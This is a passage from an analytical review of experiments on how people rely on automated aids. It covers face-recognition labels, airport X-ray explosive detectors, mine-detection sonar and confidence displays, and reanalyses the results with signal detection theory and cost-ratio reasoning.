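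The detector's output causes only part of the difference between these two percentages. A screener who is reluctant to reject bags will clear most false alarms and overlook most missed bombs whatever the detector shows. To measure the output's effect, researchers would have to compare these results with decisions on the same images shown without any output, as the "unresolved" labels allowed for faces.

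### Looking less or asking for less evidence

A wrong label might lead people to look less carefully at the faces because they rely on the label instead. Or they might look just as carefully but need less evidence to agree with the label than to disagree, which is a shift in criterion. Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students in their third experiment may have attended to the labels instead of the faces. If so, an employer could try to make reviewers look longer, though this would help less with reviewers who had already examined the faces.

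Signal detection theory can distinguish people who have stopped looking from people who have only shifted their criterion. Among pairs labelled "same", the label can't help anyone tell true matches from false ones, because every pair has it. People who have stopped looking will therefore answer similarly for both kinds, and their d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, will fall. People who have only shifted their criterion will say "same" more often to both kinds, with no change in d′.

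Howard and colleagues made this comparison with their paper booklets, in which half the labels were wrong.

| Label | Different people judged "same" | Same person judged "same" | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The labels shifted the volunteers' criterion (how readily they gave one answer over the other), but any change in d′ (how well they told the two cases apart) was too small to distinguish from chance. Labels attributed to a computer and to a human had almost the same effect, even though 18% of the volunteers asked about trusting other people to identify someone said they did not, compared with 8% of those asked about computers.

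Howard and colleagues conclude that the labels did not draw attention away from the faces. Their evidence favours that view but does not settle it, because d′ was slightly lower with "same" labels than without labels, and the experiment was not precise enough to rule out a modest loss. The volunteers also had no time limit and did not have to watch several gates, so labels might still draw a tired officer's attention away from the faces when there is a queue.

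Fysh and Bindemann's percentages allow the same calculation. When students tried to ignore the labels, their d′ was 1.16 under "same" labels, 1.08 under "different" labels and 1.04 under "unresolved" ones, so the labels did not reduce it. When students checked each pair, d′ was 0.99, 0.94 and 1.14 in the same order, so the labels may have reduced it slightly. The criterion moved much more, from 0.06 under "different" labels to −0.54 under "same" labels. A shift in criterion therefore explains most of the effect in these two experiments too. The third experiment gave students more reason to stop looking, but each student saw only one mislabelled impostor, which is too few for a reliable d′.

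### When the image shows little

Someone who can barely see a face should give a reliable system more weight than someone who can see the face clearly, because the ideal reviewer shifts their decision criterion further when the image shows less.

Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, tested how hiding part of a face changes how much a verdict influences people. To make the masked pairs, they added a digital mask to one of the two photographs. The verdicts, attributed to a computer, were right half the time. In the first study, with 150 people, the criterion (the threshold for answering "same") differed by 0.21 between "same" and "different" verdicts for unmasked pairs, and by 0.45 for masked pairs. When the computer wrongly called a pair "same", people accepted it as the same person 33% of the time for masked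 pairs, compared with 21% for unmasked pairs.

People's accuracy dropped from about 80% without masks to between 63% and 70% with them, depending on the verdict, but their average confidence stayed at 1.88 on a scale from 0 ("not sure") to 3 ("absolutely certain").

Barragan and colleagues treat the growing influence of the verdicts as a weakness of human review. Much of the growth, though, is what an ideal reviewer would show. If a reviewer believes that a verdict is right with probability q, the best gap between the criteria after "different" and after "same" is:

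gap = 2 × ln[q / (1 − q)] / d′

Masks lowered people's d′ from about 1.70 to 0.93. If people's view of the computer stayed the same, this would make the best gap 1.8 times as wide. The observed gap was 2.1 times as wide. Solving the formula for q shows that people behaved as if the verdicts were right about 54% of the time without masks and 55% with them. These are rough figures from group averages, but they suggest that people relied on the computer more because they could see less, and that their view of it hardly changed.

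The steady confidence is therefore more worrying than the larger shift, because a reviewer who feels as sure as before has no reason to ask for a better photograph or a second opinion. In a second study with 497 people, however, those who judged masked faces with the computer's help were less confident than a control group who judged uncovered faces without it. The instructions also stated the computer's supposed accuracy, so either the masks or the reminder that it made errors could have lowered confidence.

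In that second study, the verdicts also had less influence. The criterion gap was 0.16 for people told the computer was 65% accurate and 0.25 for those told it was 95% accurate. By the formula, the 95% group behaved as if the computer were right only about 53% of the time, yet they still accepted 32% of the pairs that it wrongly called "same". People can thus give a system far less weight than its stated accuracy warrants and still follow many of its errors.

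### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook and colleagues designed a drone task in which participants had to rely on a brief memory and never learned whether their answers were right. In the first experiment, 135 participants worked with either a life-sized robot or a projection of it. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs. It then disagreed with a random half of their answers.

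Participants reversed their answer 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed but only 1.2% of the time when it agreed, so second thoughts alone do not explain the reversals. Participants' first answers were 72.1% accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. It made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen.

Participants gave way more often when their first answer was wrong. Assuming that their first answers were as accurate on these images as on the rest, the published figures imply that they reversed about 72% of their wrong answers and 53% of their right ones. If they had been equally likely to reverse both, their accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it, with an average initial rating of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. Participants who thought the robot was more intelligent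 also followed it more often, which suggests that they were responding to its apparent competence and not just being polite.

Participants wrongly believed that the robot's answers were informative, and the task made this mistake hard to discover. A robot that was right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the participant's, would have agreed with a typical participant on about eight of the 12 images. The random robot agreed on six. Few people could notice that difference in one session. Holbrook and colleagues call switching after a disagreement overtrust, and it badly reduced accuracy. But switching is the best choice for anyone who believes that the robot is more likely to be right than they are.

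Participants also took the consequences into account. They were less likely to reverse an answer of "ally" than an answer of "enemy", and less likely to reverse a decision to hold fire than a decision to fire. Advice in favour of killing therefore had less influence than advice against it, and participants resisted the robot's wrong "enemy" labels more than its wrong "ally" labels. This makes sense if killing an ally is worse than letting an enemy escape, though a commander who feared a missed attack might weigh the errors differently.

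The second experiment varied how humanlike an on-screen robot appeared. Participants again reversed most of the answers the robot disagreed with, and they trusted the most humanlike version modestly more than the least humanlike one.

### Naming a suspect without evidence

Klichowski (2020), in *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, gave 1,500 participants in an online experiment almost nothing to judge by. They imagined a police officer in a room with six other people, one of whom was a terrorist who would kill everyone in a minute. The officer had a fictional app that scanned faces and showed how many Facebook friends each person had and how often they posted. Participants had to say whom the officer should eliminate.

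Persons C and F were average on both measures. Without advice, almost nobody chose either, and 34% chose person E, the most common choice. When participants read that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C and 24% chose E. In a laboratory version with 55 participants, a humanlike robot chose C in front of them, and over 85% then said they agreed. When the researchers later told them that the choice made no sense, participants replied that the robot must have known something that people could not.

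The number of friends someone has on Facebook does not show whether they are a terrorist, so C was no worse a guess than E, although Klichowski calls C and F clearly wrong answers. The experiment therefore cannot measure overreliance. It shows that some people will defer to an AI when they have no evidence of their own, and that 65% of the online group did not.

The evidence for the 85% figure is weaker still, because the robot experiment had no control group and 52 of its 55 participants were young women. The participants had also come to evaluate the robot's behaviour, and some may have agreed with it because the researcher had presented it as an advanced machine. Neither experiment compared the AI's advice with a person's, so, as Klichowski acknowledges, they do not show whether people copy AI more than they copy each other.

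### Telling the explanations apart

To find out whether people look less, researchers need to show the same images with right labels, wrong labels and no label, and include enough of each to calculate d′ separately for each label. They could also measure looking directly by tracking eye movements or timing how long people spend on each image. Barragan and colleagues found that answers took 10 to 14 seconds on average, but did not analyse whether faster answers were less accurate. None of these measures is enough alone, because people might look for just as long but think less about what they see, or save time on easy pairs without losing accuracy.

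People who defer sensibly to the system also shift their criterion, so a shift alone does not show that people rely on it too much. Researchers have to compare the size of the shift with what the system's accuracy would justify. They cannot do this fairly when the verdicts are random, as in the booklet, mask and drone experiments, because the justified shift is then zero. A fairer test uses informative verdicts and gives people a realistic way to learn how accurate the verdicts are, either by disclosing the true accuracy, as Carragher and Hancock did, or by giving feedback. It also helps to ask people for a first answer and a confidence rating before they see the system's output.

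Of Fysh and Bindemann's labels, excluding the "unresolved" ones, 75% were right. For a viewer with a d′ of about 1.1, the formula gives a best gap of 2.0 between the two criteria. The gap was only 0.6 for students who checked each pair, though they knew just that most labels were right, not the exact share. By this standard, they gave the labels too little weight. They missed half of the impostors labelled "same", but would have missed more if they had relied on the labels enough to get the most answers right.

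## Why do people ignore correct alarms?

When most of a system's alarms are false, people often dismiss the correct ones too, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. This can be reasonable, because a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible should dismiss some correct alarms from such a system. Whether doing so is also good for security depends on how well the reviewer can see the target and how much worse a miss is than an unnecessary search.

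### Three explosives detectors

In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger asked 122 airport screeners to search X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives, bombs and bare explosives. They compared three simulated explosives detectors, whose error rates CASRA later published. The first resembled the machines then in use, and the second had a stricter threshold. The third imitated an airport that uses the first detector on only a quarter of its bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk.

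| Detector | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | Accuracy | PPV | Alarms screeners accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 81% | 0.3 | 28% |
| Strict | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 92% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Part-time | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 88% | 0.3 | 32% |

The d′ and accuracy columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming that about 9% of images held explosives, as the PPVs imply. The typical and strict detectors were equally sensitive, but screeners accepted far more of the strict detector's alarms. The typical and part-time detectors differed greatly in sensitivity but had the same PPV, and screeners accepted their alarms at similar rates. The part-time detector missed four in five explosives but had higher overall accuracy than the typical one.

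The kind of target also mattered. Screeners found 79% to 88% of the bombs whichever detector they had. Bare explosives are harder to recognize because they have no wires, detonator or power source, and they often look like a harmless organic mass. Screeners were less confident about these targets, and with the typical detector they ignored about half of its correct alarms on them. That detector alone found 86% of the bare explosives, but screeners using it would have found only about 57% even if they had caught every one it missed.

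They accepted more correct alarms than wrong ones, so they were not ignoring alarms at random. They also cleared so many of the typical detector's false alarms that they rejected about as many harmless bags with it as with the other two detectors.

### How much of this is a mistake?

The acceptance rates overstate the cry-wolf effect because they rise with the share of alarms that are correct, even if people respond to correct and wrong alarms the same way as before. Someone who always accepts 70% of correct alarms and 10% of wrong ones will accept 28% of all alarms when 30% are correct (a PPV of 0.3) and 40% when half are correct (a PPV of 0.5).

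A low PPV also gives a reviewer a good reason to ask for more evidence. An alarm from the typical detector raised the chance of an explosive from about 9% to 30%, so it was informative, but the bag was still probably harmless. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who follows the formula for the best criterion would dismiss 43% of correct alarms and accept 24% of all alarms at a PPV of 0.3. At a PPV of 0.5, the same reviewer would dismiss 23% of correct alarms and accept 50% of all alarms.

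The real screeners accepted 28% to 32% and 48% of correct alarms. They behaved much like people trying to get the most answers right, although the d′ of 1.5 is an assumption and the real figures mix easy and hard targets. Getting the most answers right is the wrong goal for explosives, where a miss is much worse than an unnecessary search. If a miss were ten times as bad, a reviewer with the same d′ should accept 96% of correct alarms at a PPV of 0.3, and 59% of false ones as well.

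### When to search a bag that looks harmless

For a reviewer who has learned nothing from the image, the choice depends only on the PPV and the two costs. Searching is better when:

PPV × cost of a miss > (1 − PPV) × cost of an unnecessary search

At a PPV of 0.3, a miss must be at least 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary search to justify a search. But reviewers also learn from the image, and how much they learn depends on the target. Suppose 90% of wrongly flagged bags look harmless to a screener, but so do some bags that contain explosives. The table shows how often a flagged bag that looks harmless still contains an explosive. The last column shows how many times as bad as an unnecessary search a miss must be to justify searching the bag. The PPV of 0.06 is typical of the checkpoint conditions that CASRA describes.

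| PPV | Explosives the screener overlooks | Harmless-looking flagged bags with an explosive | Cost ratio that justifies a search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5% | 2.3% | 42 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 19% | 4 |
| 0.06 | 5% | 0.4% | 282 |
| 0.06 | 50% | 3.4% | 28 |

A screener who would almost certainly recognise the target can reasonably clear many alarms, but one who would overlook half the targets has much less reason to, because when an item looks harmless to them, that is only weak evidence that it is harmless. Clearing alarms on harmless-looking items always leads to some underreliance, but this is a mistake only when the cost ratio is above the one in the table, as it surely is for bare explosives.

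Nearly all the explosives at a checkpoint are tests, so real bombs are far rarer than these PPVs suggest. Suppose one bag in ten million held a bomb and a search cost 5 euros. The typical detector would raise about 2.3 million false alarms for each bomb it found, and searching all those bags would cost about 12 million euros. That is still much less than the loss of an airliner and its passengers. But the screener has to deal with the false alarms and the queue, and would probably never encounter a real bomb.

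### Why designers accept so many false alarms

Designers make the same trade-off when they choose a threshold. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* says nearly all safety-related work takes a "fail-safe approach", with alarms that respond to the slightest deviation so that they miss as few critical events as possible. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* (2025) describes the same tendency across fields. According to the National Academies, US officials knew that checked-baggage scanners could raise far more false alarms in airports than in certification tests, but still thought it important to install them.

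The three thresholds from the thousand-bag example show why this can make sense. The last three columns give the total harm from each threshold, counting each miss as 10, 50 or 1,000 unnecessary searches.

| Threshold | Misses | Unnecessary searches | Miss = 10 | Miss = 50 | Miss = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 42 | 82 | 242 | 4,042 |
| Middle | 2 | 98 | 118 | 198 | 2,098 |
| Lenient | 1 | 176 | 186 | 226 | 1,176 |

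The strict threshold is best when missing one threat is less bad than 28 searches, and the lenient one is best when it is worse than 78. This comparison assumes that staff search every flagged bag. If screeners can clear alarms on screen, the lenient threshold may lose its advantage. For example, if they accept 90% of correct alarms at the strict threshold, they stop about 14 threats. At the lenient threshold, they would have to accept at least 76% of correct alarms to stop as many. A designer who chooses a threshold from the detector's error rates alone ignores how screeners react to its alarms.

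In medicine, *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* covered about 3,000 patients whose doctors examined the bowel by camera, some with software that marked possible growths. Both systems detected every growth in tests without doctors, but only the one with fewer false alarms helped doctors find significantly more precancerous growths than they did without software. The systems may have differed in other ways, and false marks could distract doctors without making them distrust the correct ones.

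### Equal accuracy in a search for mines

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) varied false alarms while keeping a system's accuracy constant. They asked 70 people from a university community to find naval mines in sonar images of the seabed. The researchers had digitally inserted a mine into half the images. Participants viewed two blocks of 50 images without help and two blocks of 100 with a system that drew a rectangle around suspected mines. The system's threshold differed between the two blocks of 100.

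| | Fewer false alarms | More false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Mines flagged, of 50 | 39 | 45 |
| Mine-free images flagged, of 50 | 6 | 12 |
| Overall accuracy | 83% | 83% |
| Alarms that were correct | 87% | 79% |
| Unflagged images without a mine | 80% | 88% |

Participants had more reason both to accept an alarm and to search an unflagged image at the first setting than at the second. Someone who knew only that the system was 83% accurate could not adjust to either setting.

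Before each assisted block, half the participants learned whether the system was on its higher or lower setting and what its false alarm rate was. These participants trusted the system more than the uninformed group did, but neither group trusted it less when it raised more false alarms.

Knocton and colleagues measured reliance by the participants' criterion, meaning how reluctant they were to report a mine, and did not report how often they accepted alarms. The uninformed group's average criterion was 1.12 when the system gave fewer false alarms and 1.01 when it gave more, so they reported mines more readily when the system raised more alarms. The cry-wolf effect would have made them report mines less readily. Accepting the same share of alarms in both blocks would produce this result, because the system raised 57 alarms in the block with more false alarms and 45 in the other. The informed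 group's criterion hardly changed, at 1.12 and 1.09, which suggests that they discounted the more frequent alarms slightly.

The uninformed group's shift in criterion may have been an improvement. Both groups were reluctant to report mines even though half the images held one, so the shift brought the uninformed group closer to a neutral criterion. Knocton and colleagues instead see the informed group's steadier criterion as the improvement, because the number of mines had not changed.

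Knowing the false alarm rate did not significantly improve detection. In both groups, sensitivity was lower with the high-false-alarm system than in the second unaided block, when people had already practised. Accuracy was 84% in that block, 81% with the low-false-alarm system and 82% with the high-false-alarm system, so people did not benefit from a system that was no better than they were.

The wording of the instructions weakens the test of disclosure. The script gave the false alarm rate as 12% or 24% "of the trials", but those were the rates for mine-free images. The true shares of all trials were 6% and 12%. If the options in the published script follow a consistent order, participants were also told that the setting with more false alarms might find fewer mines, when it actually found more.

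The experiment also provides little evidence about systems whose alarms are mostly wrong. At least 79% of these alarms were correct, so participants had little reason to ignore them. If only 2% of images had contained mines, about 12% and 7% of alarms at the same two settings would have been correct.

### Does telling people the false alarm rate help?

Screeners in the laptop experiment by Huegli and colleagues dismissed about half of the detector's correct alarms, even though they knew its hit and false alarm rates and had practised on 56 images with feedback. The experiment had no uninformed group for comparison, so disclosing the rates may have helped somewhat, but it did not solve the problem. Screeners' ratings of their trust in the detector did not reliably predict how many correct alarms they accepted.

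The rates they received also left out the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alarms that were correct, which was only 12 of 46. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell people the PPV instead.

The closest recent follow-up, the 2025 experiment on miscues by Huegli and colleagues, had a more encouraging result. Screeners were again told the rates, and they practiced with feedback. The detector flagged 75% of the bombs, and screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs. Even if they found every unflagged bomb, they must have accepted at least 87% of the correct alarms. Yet they rated their trust in the detector at only about 3 out of 7.

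Disclosure probably does not explain the difference from the laptop experiment, because both groups of screeners received it. The PPV was higher, at 60%, and no laptop or other device hid the bombs' parts. The experiment did not vary either factor separately, and it compared kinds of false alarm, not different PPVs, so it does not replicate the 2020 study.

In the 2026 subway experiment, Zhou also told participants how reliable the system was. With the plain alarm, their sensitivity was higher than the system's at all three reliability levels. But each level had only six people, and Zhou had excluded a participant for being less accurate than the system. Someone who ignored many correct alarms could be excluded for the same reason. Zhou did not report how often people accepted alarms.

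Explaining why false alarms happen has not worked better. In *Some cues are more equal than others* (2020), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues told half of 120 students that the system could mistake a harmless object for a similar-looking weapon. These students took longer to respond than the others but were no better at finding guns and knives.

The evidence is stronger for taking the decision away from the screener. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler et al., 2018) compared letting screeners clear alarms on screen with automatically sending every flagged bag to a second search. The automatic procedure found more explosives, with slightly more false alarms. Hügli and colleagues recommend clear instructions on how to respond whenever the PPV is below 0.5, and CASRA specifies that screeners should send on every flagged bag. A PPV below 0.5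 is a sensible warning that people will start to dismiss alarms, because each alarm is then more likely to be wrong than right. But if a miss is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary search, searching is still worthwhile at any PPV above about 1%.

CASRA considers it feasible to search 5% of bags without extra staff, but not 20%. It expects newer scanners that use computed tomography to bring false alarm rates below 5%, which would make the automatic procedure practical, but most alarms would still be false. If 1% to 2% of images contained explosives, a detector with an 80% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would have a PPV of only 14% to 25%. Its false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8% to 1.6% for half of its alarms to be correct.

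## Does showing a probability or score improve decisions?

A plain alarm looks the same whether an image barely passed the system's threshold or passed it easily. A graded output shows the difference, for example as a similarity score or as a "Warning" that ranks below "Danger". People notice these differences and often adjust their confidence accordingly. But graded outputs have rarely made people more accurate, and there is no good evidence that they help people correct more of the system's errors.

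A score may also change how readily people say "match", how confident they feel or how long they take, without changing their accuracy.

### Scores and verdicts when impostors are rare

*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) compared showing people a score with showing them only a verdict, using real outputs from a very accurate face recognition system. The researchers recruited Londoners online and showed them 160 pairs of male faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs showed different people. Participants judged each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then saw the system's output for that pair and judged the pair again.

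In one experiment, 54 participants saw the system's similarity score, from 0 to 1, and knew that the threshold for a match was 0.5. In another, 56 participants saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups knew that about 10% of the pairs were mismatches and that the system had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs.

Scores and verdicts raised people's sensitivity by about the same amount. Both groups took 22 minutes on average, so reading a score did not noticeably slow people down. The system was right on all 160 pairs, but nobody in either group got them all right, so everyone overruled it at least once.

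People who saw verdicts had a lower criterion than people who saw scores, meaning that they answered "match" more readily. This difference was already present in the answers they gave before seeing the output for a pair, and seeing the output did not reliably widen it. The verdicts therefore seem to have changed people's expectations as well as their individual decisions. After many "match" verdicts, people may have come to expect the next pair to match too. In the verdict group, the criterion for unaided answers fell early in the session and then levelled off, while in the score group it drifted more slowly.

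Mueller and colleagues conclude that showing a verdict without a score pushes people towards "match", but their third experiment suggests that scores may instead reduce a lean people already have. In that experiment, 111 people judged the same pairs without any system. Their lean towards "match" did not differ reliably from that of the verdict group, but it was stronger than that of the score group. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the unaided people had already rated every pair for similarity, and the three groups took part in separate studies instead of being assigned at random.

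Other experiments also found that people lean towards "match" when mismatches are rare. Kokje and colleagues showed 78 people three blocks of 40 face pairs with a network's verdicts. Mismatches made up 50%, 10% or 5% of the pairs in a block, and participants were not told that the share varied. They had little or no bias in the 50% block, but leaned clearly towards "match" in the other two. Their overall accuracy did not change reliably between blocks, and wrong verdicts reduced it by about as much in each. The experiment provides little evidence about how well people catch rare impostors, because the 5% block contained only two mismatches, one of which carried a wrong verdict.

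Whether leaning towards "match" is a fault depends on the goal. If 90% of pairs match and a reviewer has a d′ of 1.5, the criterion that gives the most correct answers is −1.46, a heavy lean towards "match". A reviewer with that criterion would be right on 91% of pairs but would accept about three in four impostors. At a border, missing an impostor matters much more than delaying a genuine traveller, so the scores moved people in the better direction, away from "match". But since sensitivity was the same in both groups, catching more impostors this way means questioning more genuine travellers.

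Mueller and colleagues asked about trust only in the verdict experiment, where people's general trust in AI was unrelated to how much they improved with help. People who were better at matching faces on their own made better use of the verdicts, with a correlation of 0.37 between their unaided accuracy and the share of their possible improvement that they achieved. In the 2024 study by Carragher and colleagues, people who had more trust in the particular system did improve more.

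### Borderline cases

For each pair, Mueller and colleagues also measured how far the output moved people's ratings along the six-point scale, as a share of the furthest they could have moved. Moving from 4 ("guess same") to 5 ("think same") covered half the distance to 6. People who saw scores moved their ratings a long way when the score was far from the threshold and only a little when it was close. The correlation between score and movement was 0.68 for true pairs and 0.63 for mismatches. Among people who saw only verdicts, both correlations were close to zero, because they could not know which pairs were borderline.

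So untrained people can read a similarity score sensibly. But their caution about borderline scores could not improve their decisions with this system, because it was right about those pairs too. Accepting every output was the best response, so growing equally confident about all of them did no harm. Caution about borderline scores can help only if the system makes errors on those pairs.

Kokje and colleagues used a network that did make errors. In the third experiment of their 2026 series, 75 people judged 160 face pairs on a similar six-point scale. They saw only the network's verdict for half of the pairs, and saw both the verdict and the similarity as a percentage for the other half. The network was right on 74 of the 80 pairs in each half. Most of its errors had similarities close to the cut-off, so the percentage could have helped people spot them.

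Kokje and colleagues found that people performed 1.13% better when they saw the percentage, or about one more correct answer in 80 pairs. The improvement was reliable only when the AI's verdict was right. When it was wrong, people did slightly worse with the percentage than without it, although that difference could be due to chance. Across both formats, performance was 29.2% lower on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Harder faces may explain some of that drop, as in the first experiment of the series.

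When the percentage was shown, sensitivity was also higher on pairs where the network's verdict was right, which Kokje and colleagues read as a possible sign that people discriminated better. This is weak evidence because anyone who agrees with the network on those pairs is right, so people who simply follow its verdict more often will appear more sensitive. The slight drop on pairs with a wrong verdict fits this simpler explanation.

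People also answered "definitely" more often when they saw the percentage, but at the end of each block they did not rate themselves as more confident or the AI as more useful.

These people did not become cautious near the cut-off, as those in the London experiment had. Kokje and colleagues suggest that a score shown next to a verdict strengthens belief in the verdict, while a score shown alone makes people weigh it up. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. The Londoners gave their own answer before they saw the score, and Mueller and colleagues had rescaled the scores so that the threshold was in the middle, at 0.5. In the other study the cut-off was equivalent to a similarity of 60%, so the network labelled a pair with 58% similarity a "mismatch", which would have confused anyone who assumed that the boundary was 50%. With only six wrong verdicts in each format,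 the researchers could also have missed a modest improvement in how often people corrected them.

In Kokje and colleagues' first experiment, telling people the system's overall accuracy did not reliably change their performance either. The researchers presented the same network as 95% accurate, as 70% accurate or with its accuracy undisclosed, and found no reliable difference between the three. The faces were fairly easy, and 30 of the 94 participants beat the network's accuracy in the block where they had no help, so there was little room for any display to improve the result.

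### More information, same decisions

In a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, *Optimizing Face-matching with Artificial Intelligence (AI) through Trust Calibration*, Ng (2024) tested dissimilarity scores, which are higher when two faces look less alike. In the main experiment on these scores, 36 people judged one block of face pairs with only the labels "same" or "different" and another with both labels and scores. They also rated their trust on every pair. The analysis covers only pairs that showed the same person.

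| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, label only | 85% | 57% |
| Correct answers, label and score | 85% | 55% |
| Trust out of 100, label only | 70 | 46 |
| Trust out of 100, label and score | 67 | 46 |

The scores changed neither accuracy nor trust. People trusted wrong labels much less than right ones in both blocks, so they could often sense when a label was wrong, but the scores did not make them better at it.

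The scores had little chance to help because Ng put the wrong "different" labels on the matching pairs with the highest dissimilarity scores. Reading the scores correctly would therefore have given people less reason to reject those labels. The result shows that a score does not protect people from confident errors, but not what people would do if wrong labels came with borderline scores. The experiment also had only eight mismatched pairs, which Ng left out of the analysis, so it cannot show whether the scores changed sensitivity or criterion.

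An earlier pilot by Ng tested scores without any label. Thirty-two students judged 40 face pairs, one group with dissimilarity scores and the other without. The group with scores was right on 62% of pairs and the group without on 68%, but the difference was not significant. The network that produced the scores was no better than the students on these photographs. It gave a mismatched pair a higher score than a matching pair 74% of the time, which corresponds to a d′ of about 0.9, and the unaided group's average results give almost the same d′. If the students' errors and the network's were unrelated, ideal use of the scores would have raised accuracy to about 74%.

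Ng reports that sensitivity was significantly lower when people saw scores, but this finding is doubtful. The published test has 62 degrees of freedom, which reflects the number of independent values used, but a test of 32 people in two groups should have 30. If the analysis counted each person twice, the corrected result would no longer be significant.

People might make better decisions with a clearer display than a bare number. *Calibrating Trust Toward an Autonomous Image Classifier* (Ingram, Moreton and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of showing confidence with a display that showed none. The 74 participants saw 160 photographs of everyday things such as animals, vehicles and food, each labelled by a neural network, and could keep or replace each label. One display coloured the label red, yellow or green. Another added a percentage, and a third added a bar graph of the network's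 five most probable labels.

| Confidence display | Trust out of 100 | Labels accepted | Seconds per image | Favourite display of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 46% | 16.4 | 7% |
| Colour | 45.6 | 45% | 17.1 | 17% |
| Percentage | 47.5 | 46% | 18.2 | 26% |
| Bar graph | 45.3 | 47% | 19.2 | 50% |

Trust did not differ significantly between displays. The type of display had a small effect on how many labels people accepted, but no two displays differed reliably. The clearest changes were that people spent almost three seconds longer on each image with the bar graph than with no confidence display, and that half of them liked the bar graph best.

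Half of the labels were wrong, so the study was a good test of whether people could tell which labels to reject. On clear photographs, people kept 87% of the correct labels and 7% of the wrong ones. On photographs that the researchers had cropped and blurred, they kept 60% of the correct labels and 31% of the wrong ones. No display reliably changed these rates, even on the unclear photographs, where people needed the most help. Ingram and colleagues suggest that the formats may have been hard to interpret, or that the classifier was too unreliable for its confidence to matter. The display that users preferred was the slowest to use and did not reliably improve accuracy.

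Results are similar in simpler detection tasks. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, a Flinders University thesis, people did about equally well whether a highly reliable aid gave them binary cues or graded judgements. Bartlett and McCarley (2019) found that changing the format of the cues did not help either.

### Four messages instead of two

The 2026 subway experiment is the only one of these studies in which a graded output clearly did harm. Zhou had students search baggage images with a system that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Each student worked at one accuracy level and used three formats, with 100 images per format and nine seconds per image. The formats were the plain alarm, the graded alarm with its four messages, and an automated-decision format. In the automated-decision format, the system hid every image it judged safe, and the student rechecked only those marked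 "Danger".

With the plain alarm, average sensitivity (d′) rose with the system's quality, from about 1.8 to 2.4 to 2.8. With the graded alarm, it peaked at the 80% level and fell to 1.87 at the 90% level. That is well below the system's 2.56 on its own, so these students would have done better by following the system.

Zhou recommends graded alarms for less accurate systems, and plain alarms or automated decisions for more accurate systems. The data support only part of this advice. The plain alarm was reliably better than the graded alarm at 90% accuracy, but the two did not differ significantly at 70% or 80%, so the experiment does not show that a graded alarm helps with a weaker system. Sensitivity with the graded alarm also did not differ reliably between the three accuracy levels, so its peak at 80% could be due to chance.

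The result at 90% comes from six people, each of whom saw only 30 forbidden items in each format. Missing three of those items instead of one lowers a person's d′ by about 0.45, so a few lapses can change the average substantially. Zhou recruited 21 students but analysed 18, and does not explain why two of the other three were left out. The third was excluded for being less accurate than the system, which is hard to reconcile with the main finding, because the students who used the graded alarm at 90% were also worse than the system on average. The interaction between format and accuracy was statistically significant (p = .007), so it deserves a larger test, but it is too fragile a basis for deciding how an airport or subway should design its alarms.

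Zhou found no significant differences in speed. The students rated five aspects of trust at each of the three levels, and only one of the 15 comparisons between formats was significant, about what chance would produce. In interviews, students with the 70% system said they wanted more information even if it took longer to read, while those with the 90% system were willing to let it hide the safe images. Zhou left the automated-decision format out of the sensitivity analysis because it changes which images people can judge, so the evidence for that format is mainly these opinions.

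### When doubt is worth showing

Suppose that a reviewer accepts every confident output and judges only the doubtful cases independently. If doubtful cases make up a share w of the total, the system is right on a share a of them and the reviewer on a share r, then the gain over accepting everything is:

gain = w × (r − a)

The reviewer adds accuracy only if r, the reviewer's accuracy on the doubtful cases, is higher than a, the system's accuracy on the same cases. The system's errors therefore have to cluster in the doubtful cases, which keeps a low, and the reviewer has to be able to judge those cases, which keeps r high.

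The message frequencies Zhou published show how strongly the errors clustered. The next table gives the expected results for 100 images, with "Warning" and "Possible safe" counted as doubtful.

| System accuracy | Doubtful images | System right on these | System right on the rest | Errors among doubtful images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64 | 63% | 83% | 24 of 30 |
| 80% | 36 | 64% | 89% | 13 of 20 |
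| 90% | 16 | 63% | 95% | 6 of 10 |

A reviewer who is right on 75% of the doubtful images would gain eight correct decisions per 100 with the weakest system and two with the strongest. If the strongest system's errors had been spread evenly over all its messages, it would have been right on 90% of the doubtful images too, and the same reviewer would have lost two or three correct decisions by second-guessing it.

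The frequencies show that a student using the strongest system could have found six of its ten errors by rechecking just 16 images. This counts against Zhou's explanation for the poor result at 90%, which is that finer grades lose their value when the system is almost always right. The possible gain is small because few errors remain, but an informed reviewer should still not do worse than the system. If the drop was real, it came from how these students used the messages. They may have doubted the confident messages as well, or found four categories hard to handle in nine seconds.

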